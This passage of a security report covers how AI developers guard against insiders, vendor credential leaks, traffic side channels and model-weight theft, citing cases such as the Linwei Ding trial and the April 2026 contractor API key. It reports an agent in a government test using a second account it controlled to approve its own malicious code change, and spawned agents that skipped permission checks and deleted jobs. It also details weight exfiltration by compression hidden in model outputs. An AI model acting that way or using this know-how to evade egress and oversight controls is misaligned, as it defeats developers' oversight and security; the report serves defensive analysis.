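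3. Find and delete stray copies of the weights. Less secure copies score 3 for criminals and 5 for routine state operations, and RAND regards a small number of monitored storage systems as a precondition for many later controls.
4. Take production credentials out of evaluation sandboxes, build machines and anywhere else that runs unreviewed code. This limits the damage from a bad package or model file before the team has any reliable way to recognise one.
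5. Set up a single checked entry point for packages and model files. It takes longer because researchers have to change how they work, and it will fail if they find the official route so slow that they go around it.
6. Move untrusted jobs to separate hardware. This comes last because of its cost, though the team should order the machines early. RAND likewise recommends starting slow measures from higher levels in parallel when a company has only a few years to climb several levels.

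Fixing basic weaknesses first makes sense even for a company that fears a particular state, because a state group that can log in with a key from a public code repository has no reason to try anything harder. If the company is aiming for SL4, it will eventually need some more advanced defenses too, such as custom hardware or shielding against stray signals.

Adding new malware detections is also a poor substitute for early steps such as revoking tokens, because a revoked token stays revoked even if the attacker rewrites the malware. The Russian espionage operation in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can add detections.

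## Limiting what employees, contractors and vendors can reach

Passwords, hardware keys and encryption keep out people who have no permission to use a system, but an employee who decides to steal already has permission. He logs in with his own account and laptop and opens documents he often opens, so the logs look like normal work. The security team has to judge why he opened them, which the logs seldom show.

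Employees, contractors and vendors need some access to train the models, repair the machines and rate the models' answers. A company can limit how much each person can reach, and make it impossible for anyone to carry out the most damaging actions alone.

### Four kinds of insider

A recruited employee acts for an outside party that paid them, persuaded them, or got them the job. The North Korean remote workers of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA are an example.

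Attackers may coerce an employee with threats, perhaps against relatives in another country. The employee may have a spotless record and no wish to harm anyone, so a background check would find nothing. It helps more if employees can report the pressure without fear of losing their jobs.

An opportunist starts alone, taking material because it is within reach and might be worth something, then looks for a use or a buyer later. Some insiders do damage instead of copying, like the intern the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed for interfering with model training.

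A supplier's staff may label data, run cloud machines or maintain buildings. The developer does not hire or supervise them, and often knows only what the supplier reports about them.

People can move between these groups. An opportunist with a folder of stolen files is easy to recruit, and easier still to blackmail.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI processors, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department's list does not include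 model weights. At roughly 3,000 characters a page, two thousand pages of text come to about six megabytes, which is too little to trigger a transfer limit designed for terabytes of weights.

According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that Ding had evaded the company's internal security systems by copying and pasting the data in a way that removed identifying information. There were other signs Google could have found. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts prosecutors' claims that he never told Google about his ties to Rongshu, a Chinese technology company that had offered him the post of chief technology officer, or to Zhisuan, another that he founded in 2023. They also said an intern used his identification card several times while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, so that he would appear to be at the office. In December 2023, less than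 two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but by then he had already taken the files.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A second indictment, in February 2025, charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. But on 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit a foreign government.

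MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the copying. His seven theft convictions stand.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500. The standard range was zero to six months, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought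 it too lenient for what Ding had done.

On this evidence, Ding was an opportunist. Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen at sentencing, but his August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The August description should worry defenders more, because if a disorganised amateur could copy files from Google for most of a year, an employee backed by an intelligence service could probably do better.

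### The vendor key of April 2026

AI developers pay data-labelling vendors to supply people who write and rate answers for use in training. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at such vendors were using its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawn from the Risk Report that Anthropic published that August. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model. The flaw was in a data collection platform, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

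The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had withheld from the public because it feared misuse. The model was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

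Ninety minutes is fast, but it measures only the response. Without the tip, the contractors might have kept their access for longer.

They took no model weights and did not reach customer data or the core networks. An API key lets its holder query a model that stays on the developer's machines, so taking the weights would have required a second break-in. The holder can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this process, called distillation, the most likely harm from the incident.

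Press reports from the same month describe a similar incident, but no published account settles whether it was the same one. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They guessed the model's online location using information from a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, the request-routing software, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. If these reports are right, a weakness in a supplier's software helped outsiders find an unreleased model at Anthropic, which may never have installed that software.

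The biological filters also did not run on any of the feedback platforms' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its previous Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

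### What the controls do

Least privilege means giving each person, program and key only the access that the current task needs. If, as an illustration, each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of stealing something, the chance of at least one theft among 500 people is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Among 50 people, it is about 5%. Giving fewer people access lowers the risk whatever the true figure is.

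The same rule has to cover AI agents, which often work with the permissions of whoever started them. In an incident that rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company was monitoring neither the employee's use nor the agents, so it learned of the problem from the missing jobs.

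Under two-person approval, one person requests a sensitive action and another must agree before the system carries it out. In the group of 50, a thief would need an accomplice, and the chance that the group contains at least two thieves is about 0.1%. This protection depends on the approver reading the request. Someone who receives a hundred requests a day will start approving them unread, so a company should reserve the rule for rare and serious actions, such as copying weights, widening permissions or turning off logging. For night-time emergencies, it can let one person act alone if the system alerts others immediately and someone reviews the action the next morning.

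An approval system also has to tie each account to a different, identified person, because two accounts can be under the same control. During a British government test in July 2026, also described by rud.is, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account it controlled to approve the change.

Time-limited access expires unless the holder requests it again and gives a reason. Anthropic requires users of privileged cloud accounts to re-authenticate every hour, which helps against stolen sessions. It does little to stop the rightful owner of an account from misusing it, because they can re-authenticate each time.

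Vetting covers checks before and after hiring, including for outside jobs and conflicts of interest. Separating vendors' environments means giving vendors their own machines, accounts and keys, with no path from these to anything outside their contract.

The two cases show how unevenly these measures work:

| Control | Ding at Google | The vendor key |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Fewer of the seven categories of secrets within reach, if his job did not require them all | Probably decisive: a key limited to the contractors' assigned models would not have opened Mythos Preview |
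| Approval by two people | Little effect on everyday reading; some on bulk export, if he could not get around the export system | Little effect on the theft of the key, since the contractors asked nobody; a second reviewer might have questioned putting Mythos Preview within the platform's reach |
| Time-limited access | About eleven renewals of a 30-day permission, each with a plausible reason available | Earlier expiry, unless the same flaw let them fetch a new key |
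| Vetting | Little to find at hiring, three years before the first upload; more from later checks on outside jobs and travel | Possibly fewer untrustworthy contractors, though the flaw would have remained |
| Separate vendor environments | None, because he was an employee | Partly in place, since the contractors reached no weights or core networks; stricter separation would have kept unreleased models out |

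The vendor incident was much easier to prevent than the Ding case, because data labellers didn't need a general key to unreleased models, while Google did need engineers who understood its data centres. With people like Ding, a company depends more on noticing events that don't fit together, such as an office badge being used while its owner is abroad. Blocking uploads to outside storage would have been awkward in his case, because his personal account was on Google's own cloud service.

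### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"

Anthropic requires two parties to approve access to model weights. This is one of ten controls listed in its Risk Report, which attaches caveats to six of them but redacts the caveats and doesn't identify the six controls. According to rud.is's summary of the report, these protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Their scope excludes "sophisticated insiders" and the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

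The number of people the phrase covers is disputed. Anthropic's models also run on partner companies' machines, and some of those companies' staff may have authorised access to the weights. In an online exchange, a critic argued that the exclusion could leave hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with the opportunity and a motive to steal the weights. Many would work for firms whose interests differ from Anthropic's, and a reader of Anthropic's policy would not guess that it excludes them.

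Someone at Anthropic replied, as a personal impression, that the standard did protect against partner staff who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. They added that the company would still treat a theft by an attacker outside the standard's scope as a security incident. The critic accepted that permission to use weights differs from permission to move them elsewhere or work on them without logging, but was still unsure who was covered.

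The reply covers data-centre technicians but does not address the engineers and executives with authorised access, who were the critic's main concern. Excluding them may be honest, since a promise to stop every trusted person would be hard to keep. But RAND's SL3 covers ordinary insiders, so Anthropic's promise could fall short of that level, depending on what "sophisticated" means. A developer could settle the matter by publishing how many people, and at which companies, can read the weights, can copy them, and can do either without involving a second person.

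Anthropic's recommendation for the industry goes further than its current protections. According to thezvi, it calls for no significant increase in catastrophic risk from stolen weights, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. The company also plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. This would be more likely to catch someone like Ding, but it would also mean watching every honest employee closely.

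### Vetting by nationality or clearance

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021. A citizens-only rule would have kept him away from Google's designs, which is the best argument for such a rule. But it would also exclude many honest people. If 2,000 of a company's researchers were foreign nationals and two of them would ever steal, the company would lose 1,998 honest researchers to stop those two, and some of the 1,998 would take their knowledge to a competitor. A foreign intelligence service could also still bribe a citizen.

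At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the charges go to trial, and he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026). Unfair suspicion can also weaken security, because an employee whose relatives are under threat abroad is less likely to tell an employer who already distrusts people from that country.

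Government clearance investigations look more deeply at finances and foreign contacts than most commercial checks do. But private companies cannot issue clearances, which take time and exclude most non-citizens. Clearances also tend to come with a rule that people see only what their work requires, so in a research laboratory one team may spend weeks on an idea that another team has already found useless.

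A developer can avoid most of these drawbacks by first reducing the number of people with sensitive access. If only 30 people can copy weights or change a training run, it can vet all 30 thoroughly, whatever their nationality, and repeat the checks every year. For everyone else, it can enforce rules about conduct, such as the duty to disclose outside jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. An employer can still act on misconduct that isn't criminal. If it discovers an undisclosed post at a rival, it can withdraw access the same day without having to prove a theft.

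## Reducing what an intruder can read

Least privilege limits how many people can open a file, but an intruder who takes over one of their accounts can read whatever that person can. A developer can reduce what such an intruder gets by keeping less material in readable form, in fewer places and for less time.

### What customers' conversations are worth

People paste source code, contracts and private worries into AI systems. Their questions can reveal more than the documents, because they show what someone is planning and what they don't yet know. If a company asks a model to compare three takeover targets, an intruder who reads the request learns which companies it is considering buying.

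Governments' conversations with AI models are even more valuable to an intruder. Defense One (2026) reports, citing officials, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is using a commercial model to test the defences of American military networks. The agency is also evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A foreign intelligence service that read those exchanges could learn which weaknesses the agency had found and fix them. An agency can keep such records away from the developer by running the model on its own isolated machines, but a small ministry or company is unlikely to have that option.

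An AI assistant can also bring together material that a company stores separately. According to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*, users can give ChatGPT access to their email, Slack messages and code on GitHub. Someone who takes over a user's ChatGPT account may therefore reach all three.

In July 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI showed how this could happen at OpenAI. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, they exploited a flaw in Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's community forum, and obtained forum users' login tokens. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers could use an employee's account to read files in a repository called Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems said the repository held the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights.

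The researchers stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data, and reported the problem. OpenAI found "limited reads" of information about the repository and its code changes, then revoked the affected tokens and narrowed what forum tokens could do. A state group would have had no reason to stop. If forum tokens had given access only to the forum, the same break-in would have exposed very little.

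Other researchers described flaws that could have exposed OpenAI employees' internal messages and users' private ChatGPT histories, according to enikos.gr's *OpenAI*, which cites The New York Times. They said the company did not take their first warnings seriously enough. Some of these flaws may be the ones Hacktron found. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had already questioned the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

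### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

The intruder who got into OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023 read employees' discussions and learned details of unannounced products. The intruder did not reach source code or databases of user information, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI hield diefstal bedrijfsgeheimen verborgen*, which summarises a 2024 New York Times report.

OpenAI's leaders told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, because the intruder had taken no data belonging to users or partners. They believed he was a lone hacker rather than a state agent, and did not refer the case to outside investigators.

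This reasoning overlooks the loss of know-how, which a forum for researchers is likely to contain. It makes sense if disclosure is meant only to warn people whose data has leaked. The company may have been right that the hacker worked alone, but an outside investigation could have tested that belief, and a lone hacker can still sell what he reads.

A company can limit the damage from such a break-in by closing discussions of unreleased work to everyone outside the team and deleting old messages. Both measures make it harder for researchers to use old discussions to avoid repeating failed experiments. A team can move the results worth keeping into a restricted archive and let the rest expire.

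### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

The algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues aim to protect may concern how to train a model, improve it cheaply afterwards or run it efficiently.

In their account, four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need it, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A thief who wants a training recipe can copy the code, steal the document that describes it, or get a developer to explain it.

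Some valuable insights are small and simple. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that someone could have learned its central idea by overhearing a phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers to train a model. But the insight can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A rival who had obtained this method before publication could have made all its later models more useful.

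They list 44 ways to obtain insights. Six are new compared with RAND's work on weights:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- exploiting former employees
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights

The experts they consulted gave human intelligence the highest priority, including employees saying too much at conferences or social events, so better technical controls alone won't solve the problem.

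RAND mainly proposes compartmentalisation, dividing sensitive work so that few people can see all of it. The measures get stricter across five insight security levels (ISLs), each of which includes the measures from the matching security level for model weights.

| Level | Division of knowledge | Some of the added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Private AI systems for internal tests; monitoring of important devices | Minimal |
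| ISL2 | Informal sharing with teams that need the information | Encrypted devices; secure channels; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | Document labels; no personal devices for AI research; software that blocks leaks; an insider-threat programme | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Compartments separated by encryption | Two-person access; isolated networks; shielded rooms; travel rules; planted false information that helps trace leaks | Likely to change how the organisation works |
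| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Isolated buildings; cleared staff; separate suppliers; no remote work; on-site living quarters | Severe, with years of preparation |

A company can forbid anyone to store weights on a laptop, but programmers normally keep some code on theirs. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that hackers used poisoned versions of TanStack, a popular open-source library, to infect two OpenAI employees' devices. The hackers reached some internal source code, though OpenAI said they took no user data. Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, limits such losses. If a company cuts the number of projects an ordinary account can read from 40 to four, one stolen account exposes a tenth as many.

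The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as shielded rooms. Most participants with intelligence backgrounds considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. The experts also disagreed about whether the benefits of some measures outweighed the resulting delays to research, though few disputed that both were real.

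The evidence behind the levels is thin. RAND consulted twenty experts around a workshop in May 2025, ten of them remotely. They answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore reflects expert agreement more than a measured chance of success. RAND also doesn't rank the measures within a level, estimate the damage from particular thefts or say which insights deserve protection.

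The definition of an insight leaves a larger gap, because it covers only know-how that improves AI systems and excludes raw datasets. Customers' conversations and scientific discoveries made with a model may not count as algorithmic insights, so a developer could reach ISL4 while leaving both poorly protected.

### Encryption discoveries worth stealing

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption methods now in use. The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

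The details remain secret. A US official said the warning was not about a theoretical result that Anthropic published that week. Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report, based on one unnamed source, that the research sharply shortened the time until attackers could break P-256 and Curve25519. These are two elliptic curves, mathematical structures that many secure connections depend on.

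The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", so the warning did not mean that encryption had stopped working. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called the warning a strategic call to arms, not a tactical emergency.

Such a discovery would still be valuable to a spy. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". An intelligence service that stole a working method could use it on years of recordings. The method could stay useful long after everyone had upgraded their encryption, because upgrading protects only new messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal code-breaking methods from AI companies, though it reports no such theft.

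A laboratory therefore needs a plan for results that are dangerous in the wrong hands. The plan has to cover the model's transcripts, researchers' notes and messages asking colleagues to check the proof, as well as the final paper, because the same idea may appear in any of them. Once someone recognises the danger, the team should move the work to an isolated system, record who has seen it and remove the other copies. The hard part is recognising the danger before the result has spread through the company's ordinary tools.

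### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about today's conversations with a language model without breaking the encryption. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and many services send each token, or a few together, as soon as they are ready. Encryption hides the words but adds only a roughly constant number of bytes, so the size of each encrypted message reveals the length of the text inside. An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record these sizes and the pattern of gaps between messages.

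In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether those patterns reveal what a person asked about. They used 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers (programs that sort examples into groups) to recognise the money-laundering traffic. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions held back from training.

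They scored the classifiers on a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best one scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, and scores on them ranged from 71% to 84%.

Nearly half the questions in the experiment concerned money laundering, far more than in ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated what the results would be if there were one such conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms.

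That projection is fragile. For three OpenAI models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when recall rose from 20% to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce exactly that drop. Even if a test of that size produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13% at 95% confidence, or 13 false alarms for every 10,000 ordinary conversations, alongside at most one real target. Microsoft's own account of the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

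An intelligence service could still use a method that produces false alarms. It can watch the same person for months and investigate further only after several alarms. It can also collect more training data, which improved the classifiers in a larger test on one model.

Traffic patterns can reveal more than a single topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud*, used these patterns to sort prompts into six categories, such as summarisation and code generation, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was performing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. Accuracy on real traffic would probably be lower, because their attacker knew all the possible categories in advance and each prompt category contained only ten different prompts.

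Speeding up answers can add to the leak. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the correct ones, so the pattern of messages depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes research in which an observer picked the right prompt from a set of 50 more than 75% of the time under one common setting.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini, which resisted the fixes unusually well.

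| Fix | How it works | Score before | Score after | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing, and patterns in total size |
| Batching | Sends five tokens together | 98.2% | 94.8% | Coarser size and timing patterns; text appears less smoothly |
| Packet injection | Mixes in fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Part of the pattern, at two to three times the traffic |

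For most of the other models tested, batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes by October 2025, but some providers declined and others never replied. Microsoft says padding on its Azure service weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk, though Microsoft was assessing its own service against the attacks known at the time.

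Customers with sensitive questions can turn streaming off where the service allows it. They then wait longer for the first word, but an eavesdropper sees little more than the answer's total length and the time it took. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through an encrypted connection, which hides the traffic from the local Wi-Fi network but not from anyone who can watch the other end of the relay.

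### How long to keep conversations

Padding cannot protect conversations from an intruder who reads them in the developer's storage. The surest protection against this is not to store them, but then the developer loses evidence of misuse.

Anthropic is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models, according to rud.is. The company argues that a hacking campaign or weapons project may consist of requests that look harmless individually. It also says it has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's own systems, and that it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

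If an attacker makes one revealing request every ten days, a 30-day log will contain about three of them, while a seven-day log will never contain more than one. Old transcripts are also useful when a safeguard is found to have failed, as they were after the gap in Anthropic's biological filters.

Some customers chose Anthropic on the understanding that it would retain nothing, and rud.is predicts that heavily regulated ones will leave over the change. Their objection is reasonable, because a log kept to protect them is also something an intruder can steal.

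The extra loss from keeping logs longer depends on how long the intruder stays and what he can reach. If he reads both the stored logs and live traffic for d days, and the developer keeps logs for T days, he can obtain up to T + d days of conversations. With 30-day retention, a one-day break-in exposes up to 31 days of conversations instead of one. A year-long intrusion exposes up to 395 days instead of 365, only 8% more. Short retention therefore helps most against brief break-ins and against intruders who reach the storage but not the serving machines, and it makes little difference against a state group already reading live traffic.

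A developer can get much of the benefit with less exposure by keeping some records longer than others. It could delete the full text of conversations after 30 days but keep warning flags and request counts for a year, which would help to reveal a slower campaign. Logs of who opened the conversation store should also be kept longer than the conversations, since investigators may need them long after a break-in. Automated searches can scan all the text, while staff read only flagged conversations, and only with a second person's approval.

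### Deletion, customer-held keys and confidential computing

Deleting data keeps it from an intruder only if every copy is gone. Copies can survive in backups, error reports and datasets that researchers have made for testing. A developer that promises deletion after 30 days has to track those copies too, or an intruder could still find one that was missed.

With customer-held keys, the developer stores conversations encrypted, but the customer controls the key that unlocks them. Someone who steals a backup without the key cannot read it, and the customer can withdraw the key after a breach. But an ordinary model needs readable text to answer a question, so an intruder on the serving machine can read the conversation while the model processes it. The intruder may also be able to misuse the machine's permission to request decryption.

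Confidential computing keeps the conversation encrypted in memory even while the model is processing it, but traces of the computation can still leak it. The attack in *SparSEEty* (2026) uses such traces to recover tokens from systems with a particular speed optimisation. Confidential computing also doesn't protect text that the program writes to a readable log in ordinary storage.

| Situation | Deletion | Customer-held keys | Confidential computing |
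|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies stored conversations | Protects those already deleted everywhere | Protects them unless the intruder can use the key | No protection for readable logs outside the protected system |
| Intruder controls a serving machine | No protection for live conversations | Little protection for live conversations | Strongest of the three, though leaks remain possible |
| Intruder takes over a customer's account | Removes old history | No protection if the account can open the history | No protection |
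| Eavesdropper watches traffic sizes and timing | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Developer looks for misuse | Impossible once the text is gone | Possible only while the customer allows decryption | Possible if the detection program runs inside the protected system |

Automatic deletion is the cheapest first step for most customers. A bank or ministry that needs to keep its history has more reason to hold its own encryption keys, but only if it can manage them reliably, because it will lose the history if it loses the keys. Confidential computing best suits customers who worry about someone inside the data centre or cloud company. They should ask whether it covers the whole path their data takes, including logging and misuse detection, since one unprotected program on that path can read everything that passes through it.

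## Keeping model weights from leaving the data centre

A frontier model's weights are far larger than a design document or a chat log, so they take longer to move. But a developer can't lock them away like a backup, because every machine that serves the model to customers has to load and decrypt them to run it. If one working copy fills ten processors, a service running on 20,000 processors holds 2,000 copies.

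### How long a transfer takes

A model's one trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit a second carries 125 megabytes a second and could move them in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would take about 23 days.

An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, can extend the time needed to steal model weights from hours towards weeks. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Anthropic, in an announcement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, says that such controls "can leverage model weight size to create a security advantage".

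That advantage shrinks if the thief compresses the file first. Compressing 2 TB 16-fold reduces it to 125 GB, which cuts the 23-day transfer to about a day and a half and the 4.4-hour one to 17 minutes.

### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers already compress models, often two- to fourfold, to run them more cheaply, but a model in service has to answer quickly. A thief doesn't need the compressed model to be fast. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how small a model can get if the thief is willing to spend computing power on repairing it afterwards (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026).

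In one scenario, an APT has already broken into a server that answers customer queries and can read the decrypted weights. The attackers cannot physically remove a drive, and the defender checks that all outgoing traffic has the expected format, so the attackers have to hide the weights in ordinary answers to accounts they control. A partial copy is worth much less than a complete one, so the theft fails if the defender notices before it finishes.

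The researchers replaced small groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical groups, then trained the rebuilt model to recover lost performance. They tested this on two small open models and measured the loss with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
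| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The 1.15-bit result is about 14-fold compression (16 divided by 1.15) with some loss of performance, although Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold with no loss. The model's error on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, which means it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

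The larger model lost much more even though it was compressed less. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so this doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. The researchers suspect they are easier to compress. At 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, the weights of Meta's Llama-3-70B stayed numerically close to the originals. The researchers did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama model, so their claim that thieves could reach 100-fold compression depends on that closeness.

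A defender should still plan for at least 16-fold compression. The repair training used a billion tokens, only about 0.01% of the data used to train the original model, and a state that had stolen a frontier model could use far more.

To estimate theft times, Brown and colleagues used a simple formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the time in days and M is the model's size in bits. The factor c is the fraction of the size left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry stolen data. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 TB), at most 200,000 accounts and a share of at most one tenth. Those maximum values give the following times:

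| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

According to the paper's summary, compression cuts the time needed to steal a model from months to days, which matches the second row. The 32-fold figure is higher than any compression in the quality tests, where 28-fold compression lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. The last column therefore describes the theft of a damaged model, unless frontier models do compress better.

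The researchers also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. In the text-only case, this gives the attacker a 0.25% chance of finishing unnoticed without compression and an 83% chance with it. But they kept the daily chance the same no matter how much data the attacker sends. A defender would surely be more likely to notice 200,000 accounts extracting a whole model in an afternoon, so the times for voice and video make theft look easier than it would be.

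### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. They first trained a model so that its weights were less alike, which made them 3–10% harder to compress. This would add at most three and a half hours to a theft that takes a day and a half.

A moving-target defence repeatedly rewrites the weights in a mathematically equivalent form, so the model's answers stay the same but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo much of the rewriting with standard matrix methods. They recovered useful weights for a single layer with little effort, though rebuilding the full model looked much harder.

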